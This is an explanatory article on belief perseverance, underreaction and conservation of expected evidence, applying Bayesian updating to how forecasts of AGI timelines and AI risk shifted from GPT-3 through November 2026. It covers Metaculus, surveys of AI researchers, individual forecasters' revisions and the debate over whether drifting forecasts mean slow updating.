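# Belief perseverance and updating views on AI risk and timelines

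## What are belief perseverance and underreaction, and what rules are meant to correct them?

Belief perseverance means keeping a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. Underreaction, which psychologists also call conservatism, means changing a belief in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied both since the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with students and simple laboratory puzzles. Both ideas now come up in arguments about when artificial intelligence will match human ability and whether it could cause a catastrophe. Many of these questions will stay open for years, so people on each side often judge the other by how they change their minds. One side complains that forecasters changed their views too late, and the other complains that people worried about AI repeat arguments that events have made outdated.

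The standard for judging both errors is Bayes's theorem, which determines how far a piece of evidence should move a person's credence, the probability they give to a claim. The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who underreacts multiplies by a number too close to 1. In belief perseverance, a person multiplies by the ratio, learns that the evidence was fake, and doesn't divide the ratio back out.

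### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task that supposedly measured social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenters then told them that they had done well or badly, but had chosen this feedback at random in advance. Half of the participants later learned this in a thorough debriefing. They understood and accepted it, but the false score still affected how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do next time. In the second experiment, observers who watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing, also kept their mistaken impressions of the participants. A longer debriefing, in which the experimenters also explained how perseverance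 works, generally removed the participants' false beliefs about themselves.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, explain why experimenters invent evidence for a belief and then withdraw it. In ordinary life, nobody can say how much a good counterargument should change a friend's opinion, only that it should change it somewhat. But when all the evidence for a belief turns out to be fictitious, the belief should return to what it was before.

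Their own experiment, with 70 Stanford undergraduates, shows how far people can fall short of that. Students read about one successful and one failed firefighter, including each man's answers to a test of his preference for risk. In half of the booklets the successful man took risks, and in the other half he played safe. The students wrote a page explaining the connection, and the experimenters then told most of them that the cases were made up. Finally, the students estimated how much more often good firefighters choose the risky option than bad ones do. Among students who were not debriefed, the average answer was 51.8 percentage points if their successful firefighter took risks and −14.2 if he played safe, a gap of 66 points. Among those who knew the cases were fictitious, the averages were 36.0 and −1.3, so more than half of the gap remained, even though the students had no stake in the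 subject. The two groups could not both have found good independent reasons for their beliefs in the meantime, because they had been randomly assigned opposite conclusions.

Anderson and his co-authors attribute belief perseverance partly to the explanations people form for their beliefs. Once people have worked out why something should be true, that explanation still supports the belief after the data that prompted it are discredited. They suggest that a scientist who has explained why early humans would have settled a region will still think the settlement likely after the fossil evidence proves worthless.

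### Too little movement, and sometimes too much

The classic evidence for underreaction comes from experiments with bags of poker chips, which Ward Edwards described in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968). For example, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

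Most people say about 70%, but the right answer is about 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the sample is equivalent to four red chips, which give odds of (7/3)⁴, or roughly 30 to 1. An answer of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, which a single red chip would have justified. This fits Edwards's rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one should.

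Edwards thought that people judged the evidence from each chip correctly but combined it badly. In an earlier report for the US Air Force, *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966), he tested a remedy on 34 people who were judging fictional intelligence reports for signs of war. One group estimated only the likelihood ratio of each item, and a computer multiplied the ratios. Another group updated the running odds on their own. When the computer reached 99 to 1 for war, the people who combined the evidence themselves had typically reached about 4 to 1. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the gap alone cannot show which group was more accurate. In a smaller experiment that did have a correct answer, the computer's results roughly matched Bayes's theorem.

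For decades conservatism looked like the general rule, although Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had noticed that it shrank as each piece of evidence became less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, followed this trend to weaker evidence than anyone had before. They showed 500 people one card from one of two decks, varied how far the decks differed, and asked which deck the card came from. When the card justified a credence well above 60%, people moved too little, as Edwards would have predicted. Below 60% they moved too far, and they treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues put the crossover at 64% and fitted a curve to the answers. On that curve, someone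 whose card justifies 90% says about 83%, and someone whose card justifies 52% says about 53%.

Their explanation is that people usually know which direction a piece of news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how far, so they treat all news as moderately strong. The pattern held for 500 basketball fans, who overreacted to a basket in the first quarter and underreacted to one in the fourth. It also held in betting markets and in options on the S&P 500 share index. The probabilities implied by an option's price moved more than the news warranted months before the option expired, but by about the right amount or too little in the last two weeks.

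Most AI news bears only weakly on a question that will resolve in 2035 or later, so this work gives some reason to expect people to overreact to each item, though not necessarily to the whole stream. When the same researchers showed people three cards at once in another part of the experiment, people gave too little weight to the number of cards. Someone could therefore overreact to each week's announcements and still underreact to a year of them. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) argues that people who neglect one feature of the evidence overreact only to weak evidence, while those who neglect several may overreact to strong evidence too.

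### Conservation of expected evidence

The best-known rules for avoiding these errors, at least among people who argue about AI, come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality who is also a prominent voice warning that AI could cause human extinction. The central one is a theorem. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky starts from the fact that a hypothesis H can be true in two ways, along with some piece of evidence E or without it:

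P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E)

On the left is your credence today. On the right is the average of the two credences you might hold after looking, each weighted by how likely you are to end up with it. The two sides must be equal. Since P(E) and P(not-E) add up to 1, the terms can also go in this order:

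P(E) × [P(H|E) − P(H)] = P(not-E) × [P(H) − P(H|not-E)]

If seeing evidence E would raise your credence in a claim, not seeing it must lower your credence. The size of the rise times the probability of seeing E equals the size of the drop times the probability of not seeing it. For a given rise, the drop is therefore bigger when E is less likely to be absent.

Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 published a bitter account of their trials. Courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, since witches take care to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Any one trial used only one argument from each pair, and it sounded reasonable, but Spee had sat with enough of the condemned to hear both. By the theorem, if a good life makes witchcraft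 more likely, a wicked life must make it less likely. A court that won't accept this must treat the accused's way of life as no evidence. This is also why Yudkowsky values predictions that scientists write down in advance, because the scientists have to commit to what each outcome would mean before anyone knows which will occur.

The arithmetic works the same way for a forecast about AI. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2035, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. They think there is an 80% chance that a strong new model will appear next year, and they would then go up to 45%. If no such model appears, their new credence x has to satisfy

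0.40 = 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × x

which makes x 20%. A likely gain of five points balances an unlikely loss of twenty. Someone who would go up to 45% for the strong model but would put its absence down to release schedules has broken the rule. So has a sceptic who would take a disappointing model as a sign of a dead end and would wave a good one away as hype.

The forecaster in this example can say today that they will probably be more confident in a year. The theorem fixes only the average of their future credences, so they can still predict which way their confidence is more likely to move. This distinction matters for Yudkowsky's later use of the principle against AI forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus.

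The rule also has a gap, because a person who updates too little can still obey it. Before the first chip comes out of Edwards's bag, red and blue are equally likely, and Bayes's theorem would take you from 50% to either 70% or 30%. Someone who plans to go to 60% or 40% instead also averages 50%. You can use the rule to detect when someone counts both outcomes in favour of the same conclusion, but not to work out how far a given piece of evidence should move them.

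### Incremental updating and the forecasting tournaments

Yudkowsky later addressed how much a single piece of evidence should change a belief, in *Update Yourself Incrementally* (2007). He criticizes a habit from debate, where each side treats a single awkward fact as fatal to the other's theory but harmless to its own. Someone whose theory is that a coin lands heads 95% of the time should expect tails about once in twenty throws. When tails comes up, they should lower their confidence in the theory a little and keep watching.

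How much one tail should lower your confidence depends on the rival theory. If the alternative is a fair coin, a tail is ten times likelier under the alternative (50% against 5%), so it cuts your odds on the biased coin to a tenth of what they were. It takes four heads to recover. Yet nineteen heads and one tail together still favour the biased coin by almost 20,000 to 1. If tails keep coming, the odds will eventually turn against the biased coin, though no single throw refutes it. Yudkowsky makes an exception for theories that allow no misses. For example, one tail refutes the theory that a coin always lands heads.

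In the essay, updating "incrementally" means changing a belief by as much as the evidence warrants. Most of these changes are small because most single pieces of evidence are weak, but strong evidence warrants a larger change.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues tested something close to this idea in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020). Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015. They studied 515 volunteers and 481 questions, mostly about world politics, that stayed open for a median of 81 days. For each forecaster, they measured the number of forecasts per question, the average size of a change, and the share of forecasts that re-entered the previous number. They checked whether these habits on one random half of the questions predicted accuracy on the other half. They measured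 accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. The table shows the predicted score when one habit is a standard deviation from its average and the others remain average.

| Habit | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
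| Forecasts per question | 1.1 forecasts: 0.39 | 2.8 forecasts: 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points: 0.33 | 31 points: 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts repeating the last one | 1%: 0.35 | 37%: 0.37 |

Forecasters who made frequent, small changes tended to be more accurate, and those who restated an old number tended to do slightly worse. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question in the seasons after they earned the title and moved 11 points at a time, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample.

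Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that people should make smaller changes. Forecasters who took small steps had less to correct because their first forecasts were already more accurate. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else but improved as they went. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with changes 30% smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making the changes 20 to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%, but about two thirds of forecasters would have gained from moving further, which suggests mild underreaction. However, a separate check found that forecasts swung too much over time on average, and only the small-step group's forecasts moved by about the right amount. These results are in tension, and the study doesn't fully reconcile them.

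The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which the organisers randomly assigned forecasters to an hour of training in base rates and combining sources. Trained forecasters made changes to their forecasts that were 12% smaller than those of untrained forecasters. The researchers attribute 29% of the training's benefit to these smaller changes, although the course did not include advice to make small changes.

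It is doubtful how much of this carries over to AGI. The tournament questions closed within months, so forecasters got scores and could learn from them. Atanasov and colleagues doubt that their results hold where news arrives in a few large jumps, as in drug trials, and major AI results may be more like that than like the gradual news of a foreign election. They suggest that updating habits could help identify good forecasters on new technologies, where track records will be missing for years, but every question in their sample had an answer by the end. Small updates were a good sign in the tournament because they usually followed a good first estimate, and only the outcomes could show that the estimate was good. Someone who has shifted an AGI forecast by a year or two at a time may have started close to the truth, or may be far off and updating too slowly. If the question stays open for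 decades, there will be no score in the meantime to show which is true.

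## How have forecasts of advanced AI moved since GPT-3?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but forecasters have left a long record of revisions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, was the first language model to make many of them reconsider. Since then, a good number have moved their dates earlier by a decade or more, though not steadily. The Metaculus crowd drifted back towards later dates in 2021, and many well-known forecasters moved theirs later in 2025.

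A timeline here is the year by which a forecaster thinks the chance of some level of AI reaches 50%. The wait until that year is also useful to look at, because someone who answers 2060 in both 2016 and 2022 has kept the same date but shortened the expected wait from 44 years to 38.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a running median. It has two main questions on AGI, and both define it by a set of tests that one system must pass. The "weak" question opened in January 2020. It requires a system that can

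- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation;
- get 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- match the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- explore every room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The "general" question opened that August and is harder. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify the machine and can use images and sound. It must also average 90% on a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions.

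The same system has to pass every test, so the date depends on the test that takes longest to pass. A model could prove new theorems and the weak question would still be open if nobody had trained it on Montezuma's Revenge under the rules.

The weak question's median moved earlier after GPT-3, then gradually later during 2021, and was in the early 2040s at the start of 2022. That spring it dropped by more than a decade within weeks, to the late 2020s. Google had just announced PaLM, a much larger language model, and DeepMind had announced Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. The dispute over whether Metaculus moved too slowly is about these drops. ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 moved the median earlier again, but by less. The general question's median followed a similar path with later forecast dates, and was about 2031 at the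 end of 2024. A chart in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) shows that Metaculus forecasts then moved later during 2025.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

Metaculus users choose to take part, and many follow AI closely as a hobby. The research group AI Impacts has instead surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, using nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and the October 2023 survey had 2,778.

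Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked them to consider whether this would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They could ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Other respondents forecast the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

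| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for full automation of labour | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year in the six years to 2022, which included the release of GPT-3, and by thirteen years in the next fifteen months or so, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecast date for full automation moved later by 28 years in the first period and earlier by 48 years in the second.

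The same researchers changed their minds much less about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. Both of the later surveys asked about 32 of these tasks. On average, the 50% date moved one year earlier, though for 11 of the 32 it moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. But of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later since then and three had moved earlier, while the HLMI date had moved fourteen years earlier.

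The thirteen-year drop is hard to interpret because the wording of the question affects forecasts at least as much as the year in which AI Impacts asked it. Half of the HLMI respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and they placed the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave the chance for set numbers of years ahead, which placed the 50% point 34 years away. The gap between HLMI and full automation is even stranger. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, yet the two dates were about 70 years apart in 2023. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out that the people forecasting full automation first had to think about particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated.

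These effects make the dates unreliable, but they don't explain the drop, because the earlier survey used both wordings too. Even the more cautious half of respondents in 2023 gave a shorter wait than all respondents combined in 2022. The change in who answered is a more serious problem. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022, and from five conferences and a journal in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a response rate of 15% of working email addresses. Researchers from the added venues held similar views to the rest, so the wider recruitment probably did not cause the shift. Still, the surveys sampled different groups, so they cannot show how far any particular researcher's views moved. The paper's newest answers were also two years old by the time it appeared in a journal in October 2025.

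### Asking the same people twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids the problem of respondents changing between surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

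The panel answered again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results for 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's answers barely changed. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

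Staying within one point is a loose test of stability, since a full point is the distance from electricity to agriculture. Among those who moved further, roughly 40 people came to expect much more of AI and roughly 30 much less after nine months of the same news, and these shifts mostly cancel out in the average. The change among superforecasters is clearer in the level they thought most likely. Their most common choice rose from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century by 2026.

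The panel's AGI forecast has no earlier answer to compare it with, but it shows how far the views of many informed people still were from those of forecasters who expect AGI this decade. Its demanding definition requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Because those dates assume AGI arrives before 2100, someone who held both of the typical expert views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, and would not pass 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065.

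One of the panel's short-term forecasts was tested much sooner, within three weeks of the survey opening. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon" by timing human experts on software tasks and finding how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a set level. When the survey opened on April 20, the record at 80% success was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than four fifths of the way from the April record to the median expert's forecast.

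### Forecasters who changed direction

Some individual forecasters publish their numbers, so readers can see how their forecasts changed and why. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a leader of the forecasting team Samotsvety, have the fullest records. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within three years.

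Their past medians for AGI appear in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 figures below include a later revision of about a year and a half, which the project announced that month.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
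| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's first two medians are rough guesses based on the chances he gave for 2040, and his November 2020 median refers to a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Even so, his forecasts changed mostly before ChatGPT was released, while Lifland's changed later, over several years.

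Lifland has been unusually candid about the reasons for these changes. In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because people drawn to AI safety seemed likely to favour them. Lifland moved to 2050 a year later, after AI did far better on MATH and MMLU, two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, than either Lifland or the wider crowd had forecast. By mid-2024 Lifland's median was 2035, partly because Lifland had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. That might be a sensible response to what those people knew, or it might be social pressure, and it is impossible to tell which from the record. Samotsvety as a group also expected AGI considerably sooner by 2023 than it had the year before, giving it about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

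In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both reversed direction and moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo first moved from 2027 to 2028 in February, persuaded by an argument about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real research. He suspected that a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had primed him to accept it. In July Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 after correcting errors in the project's model and taking account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In December the project released a replacement model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that this was largely because the new model assumed AI would speed up research less before that point.

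Progress had not slowed in the meantime. Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But there had been good arguments that progress in 2025 would be much faster, with models completing eight-hour tasks with 50% reliability by August, and this didn't happen. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with this reading when he moved his forecast to the end of 2029. Forecasters who had allowed for such rapid progress had good reason to move their forecasts later when it didn't occur, even though 2025 was faster than previous years.

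Several newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. They treated 2027 as a confident prediction, although it had only been the single most likely year, and compared it with the project's new medians.

Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. FutureSearch charted 14 people and organisations, along with Metaculus, that had published at least two dated forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better and more cheaply than people. Most moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved earlier. FutureSearch stretched some forecasters' definitions to fit the chart, and the forecasters read one another's work, so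 their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

The project first returned to earlier dates in its forecasts for coding. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. In April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the change. METR had revised its test, and new models kept to the fast recent trend, so the forecasters now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five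 and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo. He cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

### November 2026

A much larger revision followed in November, after METR staff had spent three months inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though no figure from 1.3 to 3 times would have surprised them, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under the most aggressive version of their model.

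In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028. Simple extrapolations of recent trends mostly pointed to the second half of 2027, but one based on AI company staff's own reports of how much more productive they had become pointed to mid-2028.

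If the measurement is sound, forecasters should change their views a lot after a result their model had given almost no chance. The result would be much less surprising if the true value were at the bottom of METR's range. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and had not settled on why their model had been wrong.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast in the same weeks. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13 he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

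METR's findings were part of the reason, but *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) puts more weight on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high school competition, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI systems can prove theorems but show little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want any change that makes a model train more cheaply or perform better. Current models are good at persistent trial and error on well-defined problems, so they could achieve more in AI research this way than in mathematics.

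Some of those who took METR's report seriously thought the reaction had gone too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction in which forecasts had moved but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he also complains that many people were only making changes they should have made months before. Tadepalli, who wrote *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), at first endorsed the findings but grew less comfortable with them. METR measured how much AI was speeding up AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this research can be automated, but they think AI would still need data from the outside world to master everything else. The report contains no evidence on whether it would. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the speed-up came from giving researchers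 more computing power for experiments.

Of those who debated the question that month, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation the latest, with a median of 2040. In a conversation published on November 27 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a feedback loop in which AI finds better ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Kokotajlo thinks this loop would more likely than not produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at 10 to 20%, because there is too little evidence that the loop would run for long.

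Even Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated that year. If it isn't, he will have to move his forecast later again, but that alone would not show that Erdil was right about 2040.

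## Does repeated movement in one direction mean that people updated too slowly?

When the median on Metaculus's weak AGI question fell by more than a decade in the spring of 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the forecasters twice. On April 18, after a drop of about five years, he wrote that a slightly better Bayesian spends life watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" to views that the better Bayesian reached six years earlier. That person's own beliefs, he wrote, can follow a "random epistemic walk" that onlookers can't predict. On May 12, after another drop of about five years, he complained that people were waiting for events to teach them what they could have worked out without new information. He added that the latest news had not changed his own view.

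People disputed two of Yudkowsky's claims. One was that informed people should have expected systems like PaLM and Gato by about the time they appeared. The other was a general claim about reasoning, that views moving steadily in one direction are a sign of poor updating.

### Should forecasters have expected the news?

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Metaculus user Jotto999 (2022) compared Yudkowsky to a market pundit who always warns of a recession, never says when, and takes credit each time share prices fall. To earn a track record, forecasters have to write down probabilities in advance, on questions clear enough that everyone will agree on the outcome, and do it often enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had not posted a distribution of dates. He thought naming years was harmful, partly because his stated probabilities might be worse than his intuitions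 and partly because of the effect on people's mental health. He did concede that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

Yudkowsky answered that in his April remark he had implicitly predicted that Metaculus would move again within three years, and that it had done so within a month. But the medians were so volatile that this prediction was easy to get right. Another forecaster gave an 80% chance that the median on the general AGI question would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later. Both happened, as the median went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, and later to 2038.

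Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Jotto999 about track records but sided with Yudkowsky on Gato. DeepMind had only combined components published over the previous few years, so he thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier.

David Johnston, who had a forecast on the weak question, explained why Gato was still informative. The question requires a single system that can both handle language and play Atari games. Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to build one, so it might have appeared long after it became possible. Johnston's forecast had been 2034 when the Metaculus median was 2042. Gato removed most of that doubt, and Johnston moved to 2026. This is a good reason to change a forecast on that question, but it has little to do with how close AGI was. It also can't explain the April drop, which came before Gato.

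### Why a sound forecast can drift

Gregory Lewis objected to the general claim. Conservation of expected evidence requires only that your future credences average out to your current one, and a symmetrical random walk is just one pattern that meets this requirement. A small step up can be very likely, as long as there is a small chance of a big step down.

The simplest cases have a deadline. Suppose you will roll a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and the question is whether you will roll a zero. The chance is 65% at the start. After one day without a zero it is 61%, then 57%, then 52%, and before the last roll it is 10%. Each day, the right forecast has a 90% chance of falling and a 10% chance of jumping to 100%. Someone who starts at 10% because they expect the falls will be wrong more often.

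Lewis's election example shows that a deadline isn't necessary. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. If that was right, most of what forecasters knew favoured Macron, so the next piece of news would probably favour him too. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, while bad news would be more surprising and might lower it to 54%. If good news has a two in three chance, these average out to 60%. Once good news arrives, more good news becomes slightly more likely. A forecaster who gets everything right will therefore often see a series of small rises, because they expected good news but weren't certain of it.

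Forecasts of a date are often lopsided as well. AGI could arrive many decades after the most likely year, but it can't arrive in the past. As people learn more, their average date will usually move towards the most likely year, with a small chance of a large move to a later date. AGI dates could therefore move gradually earlier for years without anyone making a mistake. But each year without AGI pushes dates later, because it rules out the earliest ones. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, if it hasn't already arrived, has to move their date one year later every year. Metaculus reports a median date, but the theorem applies only to probabilities and averages, so the median can drift even if every forecaster obeys the theorem.

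This doesn't justify a large jump after news that people expected. If forecasters had thought a system like Gato very likely that spring, its arrival should have moved them only a little, unless its absence would have moved them a long way in the other direction. So Lewis's argument refutes the random walk idea, but Yudkowsky could still be right that Metaculus users had expected too little progress.

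Lewis also warned against taking credit when a crowd moves towards you. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, you give 99%, and nine of them happen. The crowd ends up moving your way on those nine, so you look farsighted. But the crowd has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.180 to your 0.196, because the extra penalty for your one miss outweighs what you gained on the other nine.

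Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accepted that sound beliefs needn't follow a random walk but thought drift was still evidence of sluggish updating, which is common and makes drift more likely. He guessed that the pattern on Metaculus was about twice as likely if its users were sluggish as if they were updating correctly, and admitted the figure was made up. On that guess, someone who started with even odds that the users were sluggish should move to 67%.

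Simon M took the daily median forecast on about 1,000 yes-or-no Metaculus questions and checked whether a rise on one day made a rise more likely the next day. If forecasters are updating correctly, yesterday's change shouldn't help predict the average change today, because yesterday's forecast should already have included any further rise they could expect. This is true however lopsided the possibilities are.

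Overall, Simon M found that the median tended to fall back a little after a rise, which is the opposite of what slow updating would produce. He thought this was noise, since on a question with few forecasters a single odd answer can shift the median until others correct it. On the most heavily forecast questions, there was a positive correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next. A correlation that small means yesterday's change explains only about 1% of the variation in today's, and Simon M was not convinced that the effect was real. The AGI questions draw many forecasters, so this weak sign of slow updating is the more relevant result. But the test covers changes over days, and it could easily miss people who need years to accept that a trend will continue.

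The mistaken version of the rule still appears, for example in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which says that Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update.

### Pricing in future alarm

The same arithmetic applies to risk estimates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that people, including himself, often became much more worried about AI when they tried an impressive new model, even if they had expected it to be impressive. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he describes this as a failure to connect abstract beliefs with how you will feel when you see the real thing.

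His example is GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should then be

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is far away, and when you imagine it you don't feel the alarm that you would feel on meeting it. You guess that a scary-smart GPT-6 would take you only to 20%, which gives

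0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 10% = 18%

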